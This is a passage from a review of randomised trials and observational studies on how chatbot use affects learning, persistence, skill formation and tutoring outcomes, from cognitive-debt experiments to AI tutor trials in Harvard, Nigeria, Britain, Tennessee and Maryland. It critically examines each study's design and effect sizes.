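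The researchers' own wording was sometimes stronger than their data, though. They also state on the website that ChatGPT users did worse than the group without tools "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring", which treats a difference in brain activity as worse performance. Kosmyna told Time that users "basically didn't integrate any of it into your memory networks". The study can't establish that, because it relied on a quotation test and on EEG, which measures activity in the hippocampus poorly.

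Kosmyna and colleagues released the paper before peer review because they thought the issue was urgent, and *PAUSE* still described it as a preprint in September 2026. By November 2026, however, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper about programming with AI, said that researchers had "demonstrated experimentally" cognitive debt for writing tasks. The experiment supports, with some confidence, only the narrower conclusion that people who have a chatbot write for them remember less of the text's wording and feel less like its authors.

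### Better essays without more knowledge

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 117 university students to revise an essay with ChatGPT, with a human expert, with writing-analysis tools or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved the most, but the groups did not differ significantly on tests of what they had learned about the topic and whether they could apply it elsewhere.

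Fan and colleagues use "metacognitive laziness" to mean leaving the chatbot to do the planning and checking that learners would normally do themselves. They based this concern on differences in how the groups worked. The ChatGPT users' better essays did not reflect greater knowledge, but the tests did not show that these students had learned less, either. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss as large as the Middlebury effect of 0.28.

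One experiment may have found a gain in knowledge and the other none because students got help at different stages. The Middlebury students had ChatGPT while they were first learning about the topic, when an explanation could teach them something new. Fan's students got it for revision, when they had already studied the material and mostly had to improve the text. A teacher who marks only the final essay would see an improvement in both cases.

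## Persistence and the learning of a new skill

A student who has relied on a chatbot may do badly without it because they never learned the method or because they give up sooner. Exam marks such as those in the Turkish trial don't distinguish these causes well, since a blank answer and a wrong one can both score zero. In 2026, one group of researchers counted how often people stopped trying once the chatbot was gone, and another tested what programmers had learned about a tool that was new to them.

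### Fractions and reading after the chatbot disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each trial took about 15 minutes.

In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and became harder. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem with its solution, so participants in this group could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems without the chatbot. People in the AI group knew it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

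Liu and colleagues measured persistence with a "skip" button. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants knew there was no penalty for wrong ones, so the researchers treat a skip as a decision not to try. Anyone who entered a wrong answer immediately saw the correct solution.

The second trial repeated the first with 667 people and added three easy problems at the start, which everyone did without AI. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions from SAT practice material. For each question, they read two short texts, for example on whether esports are sports, and decided how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more alone.

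The table shows how the groups did on the three final problems. The effect sizes compare the AI group with the control group.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved (AI / control) | Skipped (AI / control) | Effect on solving (95% interval) | Effect on skipping (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | +0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) |
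| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | +0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | +0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The first trial probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with GPT-5 could solve enough by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers instead excluded people based on the starting problems and lost about 12 percent of each group. That trial is also the largest, so its six-point loss is the best estimate for fractions. Its increase in skipping could be due to chance.

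Skipped fraction problems counted as wrong, so skipping also lowered scores. In the first trial, the AI group's solve rate was 17 percentage points lower and its skip rate was nine points higher. In the second, the differences were six and three points. Skipping can therefore account for at most about half of the lower scores, and the rest came from people who tried problems and got them wrong.

### Why people might give up

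Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss of persistence. After a chatbot has answered several problems in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so working a problem out by hand feels like more effort than before. People who have not struggled through problems alone also don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on one they could have solved.

Lack of practice is a simpler explanation. By the end, the control group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand and had seen the solution to each one they got wrong. In both fraction trials, participants had already seen the first of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Those who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over those who had copied the answer. Someone who can't remember how to divide fractions also has a good reason to skip a problem. Practice explains the reading result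 less well, because answering five questions is unlikely to make anyone a much better reader, though it does make the type of question familiar.

Participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through. To address this, Liu and colleagues gave the control groups in the second and third trials a sidebar that disappeared at the same moment. It contained solutions the participants had already seen or general reading tips, so they had little reason to miss it. The sidebar therefore rules out the change of screen as the cause, but not the loss of something people valued.

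Such a reaction might not last. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users to give up LLMs for four days and keep a diary. Going without LLMs disrupted their work but also led them to reclaim professional values. Ten diaries cannot show how well people perform without AI, but they suggest that the first few minutes, the only period Liu and colleagues tested, may be a poor guide to the days that follow. A test the next day would help, because annoyance should have faded by then while missed practice would still affect performance.

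The stakes were also low, because participants were paid a flat fee and, unlike students in an exam, lost nothing by skipping. The trials support the prediction that chatbot users give up sooner, but mainly for situations where little depends on the result, such as optional practice.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61 percent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the control group.

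The way people used the chatbot may not have caused the difference between the groups, even though the groups had done about equally well on the starting problems. The remaining 12 percent of the AI group said they had not used the chatbot at all, and they solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, which had also worked without AI. People who ignore an available chatbot are evidently more able or more motivated than average in ways that three easy problems did not reveal. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated from the start.

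*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants received feedback intended to make them think about what they were delegating to an LLM. The feedback reduced their reliance on the LLM for answers. On an unaided test, they scored close to the group that had worked without AI, but no better. The guarded tutor in Turkey likewise brought no gain over working alone.

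### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

The people in Liu's trials had learned fractions at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

The participants were 52 programmers who used the language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. All had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts,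 reading code and finding errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 and 67 percent. Either way, the loss is much larger than the 5.4 points in the Turkish trial. The effect size is −0.74, but with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −1.3.

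The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance, although four people in the control group ran out of time and nobody in the AI group did. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The trial gives no evidence that AI makes people slower, although the programmer Sean Goedecke noted in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber".

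Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's higher scores to the errors its members had to fix. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and the groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors. Fixing some of these errors required knowledge that the quiz tested. For instance, Python shows a warning when a program creates a task but never waits for it to run, and a programmer can't fix that without understanding how Trio handles tasks. The assistant reduced the number of errors, but the researchers did not test whether running into more of them would have raised anyone's score.

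Shen and Tamkin had difficulty getting participants to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. Strict warnings in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25 percent. They then switched to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Trials without such checks may underestimate differences between the AI and control groups, because some of the control group will have used AI too.

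### Which programmers learned with AI

From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
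| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts learned roughly as much as the control group and were slightly faster. This fits the distinction between complementary and substitutive use, but the groups are tiny and their members chose how to work. The four who kept asking AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were already struggling. The 86 percent figure comes from two people, so it is hardly evidence that asking for code first is the best way to learn.

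Participants who typed in the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were about the same. This matters to teachers who hope that making students write out AI's answers will help them learn.

Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers seem to have noticed the loss. The AI group reported learning less than the control group did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They gave these responses after taking the quiz, which may have made the gaps obvious.

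The assistant was a chat window, so participants still had to ask for code and put it in place. Shen and Tamkin expect that more autonomous coding tools would reduce learning further, because they leave the person less to do. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also gave the quiz immediately, so the trial did not measure how much either group would remember a month later.

### Other trials with professional tasks

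Larger experiments do not always find a loss. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants who attempted data science tasks outside their expertise. Those given ChatGPT and training in its use did better on the tasks than the control group. When the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that those who had used it did better. These consultants could do the work with AI, an ability some educators also want for students, but they had apparently gained no technical knowledge they could use without it.

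In a University of Minnesota trial, about 100 law students completed a series of tasks, some with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset and others with it only for the final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better later, even when they no longer had it. Perhaps a good summary of the law at the start helped them apply the same law afterwards. As at Middlebury, AI may help most when it explains material that students then have to use themselves. Shen and Tamkin's quiz, by contrast, tested what programmers normally learn by doing the work that AI could do for them.

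### Whether people lose skills they already have

Neither of the main papers tests whether people lose skills they already have, though both use words that suggest it. Shen and Tamkin write about "erosion" of understanding, but their participants had never used Trio before. Liu and colleagues write about deskilling, but 13 minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. Among participants in their study who asked for answers, the share of problems solved was 11 percentage points lower at the end than at the start. That drop may not show lost skill, because the starting problems each took one step and two of the final three took more.

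To test whether using LLMs erodes a skill, researchers would start with people who already have it and measure their performance without AI. They would then randomly assign some of them to use an LLM for that kind of work for several months, while the rest continue by hand. A second unaided test of equal difficulty would show whether the AI users had got worse or had only improved less than the others. If they had got worse, a third test after a few weeks without AI would show whether a little practice was enough to recover the skill. A university could do this with second-year students who can already plan an essay, though it would have to stop the control group from using chatbots for a term.

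The best-known evidence of skill erosion comes from medicine and does not involve LLMs. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, and compared procedures done without AI before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these procedures before and 22.4 percent after. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures did not significantly decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of such software. The six experienced ones found a growth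 of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. This design is a better test of erosion, although it had no control group.

Some research on LLM users relies on self-reports. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes skill erosion over three rounds of surveys, but infers it from participants' reported AI use and their confidence, which may fall even if their skills do not.

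Records of programmers' work are firmer but still indirect evidence. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, the contest ratings of users with stronger signs rose about 6 percent less than average. There was no clear difference among users who also competed in major contests that ban AI. These findings are correlations, and slower growth in ratings does not show that users lost skill.

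Call-centre staff, by contrast, seem to have learned something from an AI assistant's suggestions. Yao cites a study of call-centre records, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which the assistant sometimes stopped working. During these outages, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

The closest thing to a proper test is a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, reported in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave some of the lawyers an AI tool for drafting patents. Attorneys who did not know who had used AI rated the drafts written with the tool 0.34 standard deviations better than the control group's after ten days and 0.38 better after 90, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist,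 2026).

On day 90, all the lawyers also reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. According to the newsletter The Signal, those who had been using the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than those who hadn't, and the difference among senior lawyers was 0.45. This counts against the idea that months of AI use generally erode established skills. It doesn't rule out that the lawyers became worse at drafting, which they had partly handed over to the tool, because the test was to correct a draft rather than write one. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study, and Google, which employs six of the seven researchers, paid for it and supplied the tool.

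Junior lawyers, whose position is closer to that of students, showed no average gain in the unaided task. More of them did well and more did badly than in the control group, which Autor and colleagues interpret as AI speeding up learning for some and replacing it for others. Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence" in an interview with Lichtenberg (*The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, 2026). The evidence for this split is slight, since only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them in the control group, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026).

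## Chatbots used as tutors: trials at Harvard, in Nigeria and in Britain

Human tutoring is effective but expensive. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), reviews of randomised trials found an average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations, and intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year. A chatbot can answer a student's question for almost nothing. The best evidence that it can also teach comes from trials in which the chatbot had instructions written for teaching and students had set times to use it.

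### A physics lesson at Harvard

In autumn 2023, the Harvard lecturers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller and their colleagues tested an AI tutor in a physics course for life-science students. According to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), they used a crossover design, with the 194 students in two groups. In the first week, one group went to class while the other took a parallel lesson from the AI tutor at home, and in the second week they swapped. An unusually able student therefore raised the averages for both the class and the tutor. Each topic was also taught both ways, so an easy topic could hardly favour the tutor.

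The class was a demanding comparison because Kestin teaches mostly by active learning rather than lecturing. His students first work on problems together while he gives feedback, and he explains the material after they have struggled with it. He built the AI tutor, PS2 Pal, on one of OpenAI's GPT models. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, he gave it the same activities, the correct solutions and the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. He also instructed it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, to encourage students to try a problem before revealing anything, and to give away only one step per message.

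Students took a short test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and the researchers reported that the AI lesson had roughly doubled the gain. Those figures imply a starting score of about 2.8:

(4.4 − 2.8) / (3.6 − 2.8) = 1.6 / 0.8 = 2

The final scores differed by about 22 percent. Students using the tutor also needed less time and said they felt more engaged. The researchers think setting their own pace helped students, since a class has to move at one speed for people who already know the topic and people who are lost.

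A test at the end of a lesson cannot show what students will remember for the exam, and an early lead can reverse within days, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. The Harvard tutor made students attempt the problems themselves, so there is no particular reason to expect its advantage to reverse, but it could easily shrink. A short test on surface tension also doesn't measure what students gain from arguing about a problem with classmates, which Kestin believes is a lot.

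The students had little chance to neglect the tutor, because the researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom. Kestin would use the tutor to introduce a topic before class, the way lecturers now assign reading, and spend the class on harder problems. When he tried it as a homework assistant, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

### After-school English in Nigeria

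*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, evaluated a six-week English programme for first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, students could attend up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. They worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4.

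Teachers, who had taken a three-day course on using the chatbot, stayed in the room throughout but did not give lessons of their own. They began each session with a prepared prompt on a topic from the English curriculum. The prompts gave the chatbot the role of a tutor, drew on research into retrieval practice, and used local names and customs. Students then talked to the chatbot freely while the teacher walked around keeping them on task. At the end, the students discussed what they had learned.

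About half of the eligible students wanted to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group, which continued with ordinary school. On a pencil-and-paper test at the end, the programme group scored 0.31 standard deviations higher. The test included questions about AI and computers, which only the programme group had just spent six weeks using. On the English questions alone, the gain was 0.24, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.10 to 0.37. On the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's material, it was 0.21. The gain on the school exam is more impressive than the gain on the test's English questions, because nobody had designed the programme around that exam.

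The main difficulty is that the control group got no extra lessons. The twelve sessions offered 18 hours of additional English with a trained teacher present, and at the average attendance of 72 percent, students received about 13 hours. They would probably have made some of the same gain by spending that time with a workbook. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used older adaptive software without an LLM and raised Hindi scores by 0.23 standard deviations, though over four and a half months. A third group that stayed after school but didn't use the chatbot would have separated the chatbot's effect from that of the extra lessons. Without such a group, the trial supports the claim that the programme works but doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

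Many students also missed the final test, which 64 percent of the programme group and 50 percent of the control group took. The estimated gain is too low if only the keener control students turned up, and too high if the programme students who missed the test were mostly the weaker ones. The two groups of test-takers had similar earlier marks, and the researchers adjusted for the small difference. In a separate World Bank check, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure in the paper, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not show whether the missing students biased the estimate.

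One school mattered a great deal. When De Simone and colleagues left out Idia College, which supplied a third of the sample, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 and became only borderline significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample. A smaller sample makes an estimate less certain, however, and would not normally halve it. A rough calculation puts the gain at Idia College itself at about 0.6:

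(0.31 − 2/3 × 0.16) / (1/3) ≈ 0.6

So the programme may have worked far better in some schools than in others.

Girls gained more than boys, although the researchers warn that a girls-only school with low earlier marks may explain this. Students with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes also gained more, which counts against the hope that chatbots will narrow gaps. The poorest students still gained, but De Simone and colleagues suggest they gained less because some of them were using a computer almost for the first time and had to learn how.

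The paper equates the results with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Such conversions depend heavily on how much students usually learn in a year, and researchers disagree about that rate. Accelerate, an American nonprofit that commissions education research, equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months in another AI study, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). At that rate, even the full 0.31 would equal about one school year. De Simone and colleagues also project a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions, but this assumes that students would learn as much in the thirtieth week as in the third, which a six-week trial cannot support.

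### Human tutors check the model's messages in Britain

The third trial compared AI with the human tutoring it might replace. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for teaching. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, attended five British secondary schools that already used Eedi's maths platform for an hour a week.

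Eedi gives students short units of multiple-choice questions, each on one topic. Students who get the first question wrong receive help and try it again. For seven weeks in May and June 2025, 91 students received a pre-written hint that addressed their particular mistake, while the other 74 chatted by text with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly decided whether the tutor would write the messages alone or check messages drafted by LearnLM. Students saw the same screen either way, but they knew their tutors might use AI.

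The tutors, all qualified teachers, could send LearnLM's draft, edit it or replace it, and had to be willing to send the result as their own. Of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted, the tutors approved 74.4 percent unchanged and another 2 percent after altering one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. In the rest, the typical edit was a few words long. Pace was the most common reason for editing, accounting for 44 percent of edits, because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on. Across all the drafts, the tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

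| Help after a mistake | Correct on second try at the same question | Correct on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The middle column mostly measures assisted performance, since a student who has just discussed a question with a tutor and has only three options left should get it right. The last column is a better measure of learning, because students answered that question before receiving any help with the new topic. The human tutors' lead over a written hint falls from 26 percentage points in the middle column to less than five in the last. If the trial had stopped at the second try, both kinds of tutoring would have looked far more effective.

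LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers calculate a 93.6 percent probability that it was truly better. The evidence that supervised AI did about as well as a human tutor is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did better. Some tutors said they had picked up questioning techniques from LearnLM's drafts, and they may have narrowed the gap by using these in their own chats.

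The trial could not measure the effect of using either kind of chat for months, because the same students moved between the two. It also did not test LearnLM alone. Three-quarters of its messages needed no correction, but human tutors corrected the rest, including those written when a student was about to give up. The first benefit might be cheaper human tutoring, since 82 percent of the tutors named supporting several students at once as the most useful feature.

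Google makes the model and Eedi runs the platform, so both companies had an interest in the result. Their staff wrote the paper, which recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone who wants to build something similar. The findings are hard to dismiss on that ground, because assignment was random and the paper gives a full account of the edits. But 165 students is a small sample for a commercial claim.

### Larger trials in 2026

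Stanford's AI Hub for Education, in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 studies with strong causal evidence in November 2026, up from 20 in its March review. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools. The March review had found no such studies.

One British trial avoided the problem of extra teaching time. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) studied Medly, a tutoring platform for the GCSE science exams that English students take at about 16. For about 30 minutes a week over four weeks, students revised a topic they had already studied, using either Medly or anything else they liked. The Medly group averaged 14.0 marks out of 35 on the final test and the control group 11.4, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.48). Some control students used other revision websites, so the trial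 compared Medly with real revision.

That result also has weaknesses. Nearly a third of the 929 students never took the final test. Medly has students write long answers, which it marks against exam criteria. The test used similar questions, so Medly's users had practised the format as well as the science. An AI system marked the test answers, and the students' own teachers checked the marks. Medly paid for the evaluation, although an outside organisation and Durham University carried it out. Harrison and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

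The largest positive trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, statistics and business analytics. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to introduce them at once or a term later. The tools included coaches that asked guiding questions, practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview.

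The researchers compared each class's exam results with its results in earlier years, then subtracted the change in the control classes from the change in the classes that used AI. The estimated gain from AI was 0.32 standard deviations when they weighted by student and 0.26 when they weighted by class. Both intervals are wide, from just above zero to more than 0.5. Students took the exams under supervision and without AI, so this is a gain in learning over a full term, which the Harvard trial could not show.

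Whether AI produced the gain is less clear. The lecturers who went first also thought hard about where their students struggle, got technical support and kept revising their materials. That much work might improve a course without a chatbot. The researchers regard the lecturers' involvement as the main reason for the success. The trial has too few classes to show which tools worked.

Trials of ready-made tutors in schools have been less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students below grade level in randomly chosen year groups spent their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a free practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks questions instead of giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year compared with the usual remedial sessions. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized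 trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Even that is close to what earlier studies found for Khan Academy and similar software without an AI tutor.

The students hardly used Khanmigo. Almost all of them tried it, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that students in two other American districts used an AI reading tutor too little for researchers to find out whether it worked. The lessons at Harvard and in Nigeria consisted of talking to the chatbot, whereas in Tennessee it was optional during the exercises, and students had to admit being stuck in order to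 use it.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, came closest to isolating the chatbot's effect. In the same district, more than 6,000 students did one maths assignment on the NUMI platform. All of them had videos, feedback and worked solutions, and a random half also had an AI tutor. The researchers separately assigned some students to a "mastery" rule, under which they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A student who copied an answer from the tutor would still have to answer the next question alone.

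Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, without help, students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule scored about three percentage points higher on a question of the first type they had practised than those who had the rule alone, a difference that was only marginally significant. Having practised that type of question at all had a similarly small benefit. The two groups did not differ on the matching question from a topic they had not practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something specific.

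An AI tutor at the University of Maryland seems to have lowered students' grades. Before offering its own AI assistant to 40,000 students, the university had 15 randomly chosen instructors add it to their courses in autumn 2025, while 15 others taught without it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations, not significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and grades fell more among students whose parents had not been to university.

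With only 30 instructors, a few harsh graders could shift the result considerably, and a final grade is not the same as a score on an unaided exam. These problems are less likely to explain the drop in activity. Perhaps students asked the assistant for things they would otherwise have looked up or worked through, and so skipped the reading and discussion the course depended on. Jing Liu, who led the trial, told Barshay that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad".

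### When teachers use the chatbot

Teachers' own use of AI may also affect students, even those who never open a chatbot. Alp Sungu, a researcher on the Turkish maths trial, tested this with colleagues in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the researchers gave a random selection of 193 teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, the teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

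Their students, among more than 2,800 in the trial, rated lessons as modestly less enjoyable, interesting and important than the control group did. Average scores on external standardised exams did not change overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers, defined by the researchers as those whose classes had low marks before the trial. Sungu suspects that strong teachers revise what AI gives them and weak ones hand it out unchanged, but the researchers did not watch lessons or examine the materials. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial measures the effect of this assistant, not of AI as a whole.

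Oreopoulos and Low describe an American trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool that gave human tutors suggestions during live sessions. It raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, with the largest gains among novice tutors. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues add that these tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. With a suggestion, the tutor still has to respond to the student, whereas a finished worksheet lets a teacher stop thinking about the lesson, much as a finished answer lets a student stop thinking.

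### What the successful tutors had in common

The successful tutors usually had reliable material to work from. Kestin supplied worked solutions, and Eedi told LearnLM which misconception lay behind each wrong answer. In Nigeria, the chatbot was an ordinary free one, but teachers supplied prompts tied to that week's topic. Students also had to do some work before they got help. Most lecturers in the 19-university trial required an attempt or an explanation before their tools would give an answer.

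These trials were also set up so that students would use the tutor. Harvard's students had scheduled sessions, in Nigeria a teacher walked round the room, and on Eedi a chat began automatically after a mistake. Khan Academy has also made its tutor, Khanmigo, start automatically. It made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, and later redesigned the site so that the tutor starts up during practice without the student having to ask a question.

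How the exercises are designed also matters. In Chung and colleagues' trial in Taipei, the system disabled copying and pasting and required students to solve each problem before moving on. The researchers found signs that well-chosen problems raised scores by keeping students engaged. NUMI's mastery rule had a similar purpose.

None of these features guarantees a gain. Students who used the guarded tutor in the Turkish maths trial learned no more than the control group, even though the tutor had correct solutions, withheld answers and was used in supervised lessons. Khanmigo also withheld answers. In Stanford's March review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) say only that tools with such guardrails "show more promise" than general-purpose ones. Most trials tested several features together, so researchers know which features successful tutors tend to have but not which ones are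 necessary.

The size of the benefit also depends on what the other students were doing.

| Trial | What the comparison group had | Test | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | An active-learning class on the same topic | Right after the lesson | About twice the gain |
| Nigeria | Ordinary school, no extra lessons | English, after six weeks | +0.24 SD |
| Eedi | A human tutor working alone | First question of the next topic | +5.5 points, could be zero |
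| Medly | Other revision, same planned time | Same topic, after four weeks | +0.33 SD |
| 19 universities | The same kind of course, AI a term later | Supervised exams | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Tennessee, NUMI | The same software and mastery rule without AI | One practised question, a week later | +3 points, marginal |
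| Maryland | The same courses without the assistant | Final grades | −0.37 SD |

The Nigerian trial is most useful to schools whose students have no help after hours, because it compared using a chatbot with getting no extra help. The two Tennessee trials are more relevant to schools that already set regular practice on good software, where adding a chatbot made little difference.

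## Records from ordinary courses

In most of the trials described so far, researchers decided who got a chatbot, for which task and for how long, whereas students in ordinary courses decide this themselves. Records of ordinary coursework can cover years rather than minutes, and they show what students do when no researcher is watching. They are weaker evidence about causes, because students who rely on AI may have earned lower marks without it too. Most records also don't show who used AI, so researchers have to infer it.

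### Two Dutch programming courses

Lehmann and colleagues studied two graduate courses in Python at a Dutch university in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The 113 students had three days to complete each week's coding exercises. They could resubmit their code as often as they liked and saw their marks immediately.

To estimate who had used ChatGPT, the researchers gave it every exercise 50 times. They then measured how closely each student's final code resembled the nearest of the 50 answers, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The average was 0.42. Short exercises have few sensible solutions, so code can resemble ChatGPT's without coming from it, and the score can't be read as the share of code that ChatGPT wrote. Students' code resembled their closest classmate's even more, at 0.71, and the researchers adjusted for this in case students had copied from one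 another.

They estimated how a student's mark on an exercise, from 0 to 1, depended on the resemblance for that exercise and on the total for all earlier ones:

mark = 0.18 × resemblance now − 0.02 × total past resemblance + adjustments for the student, the exercise and other factors

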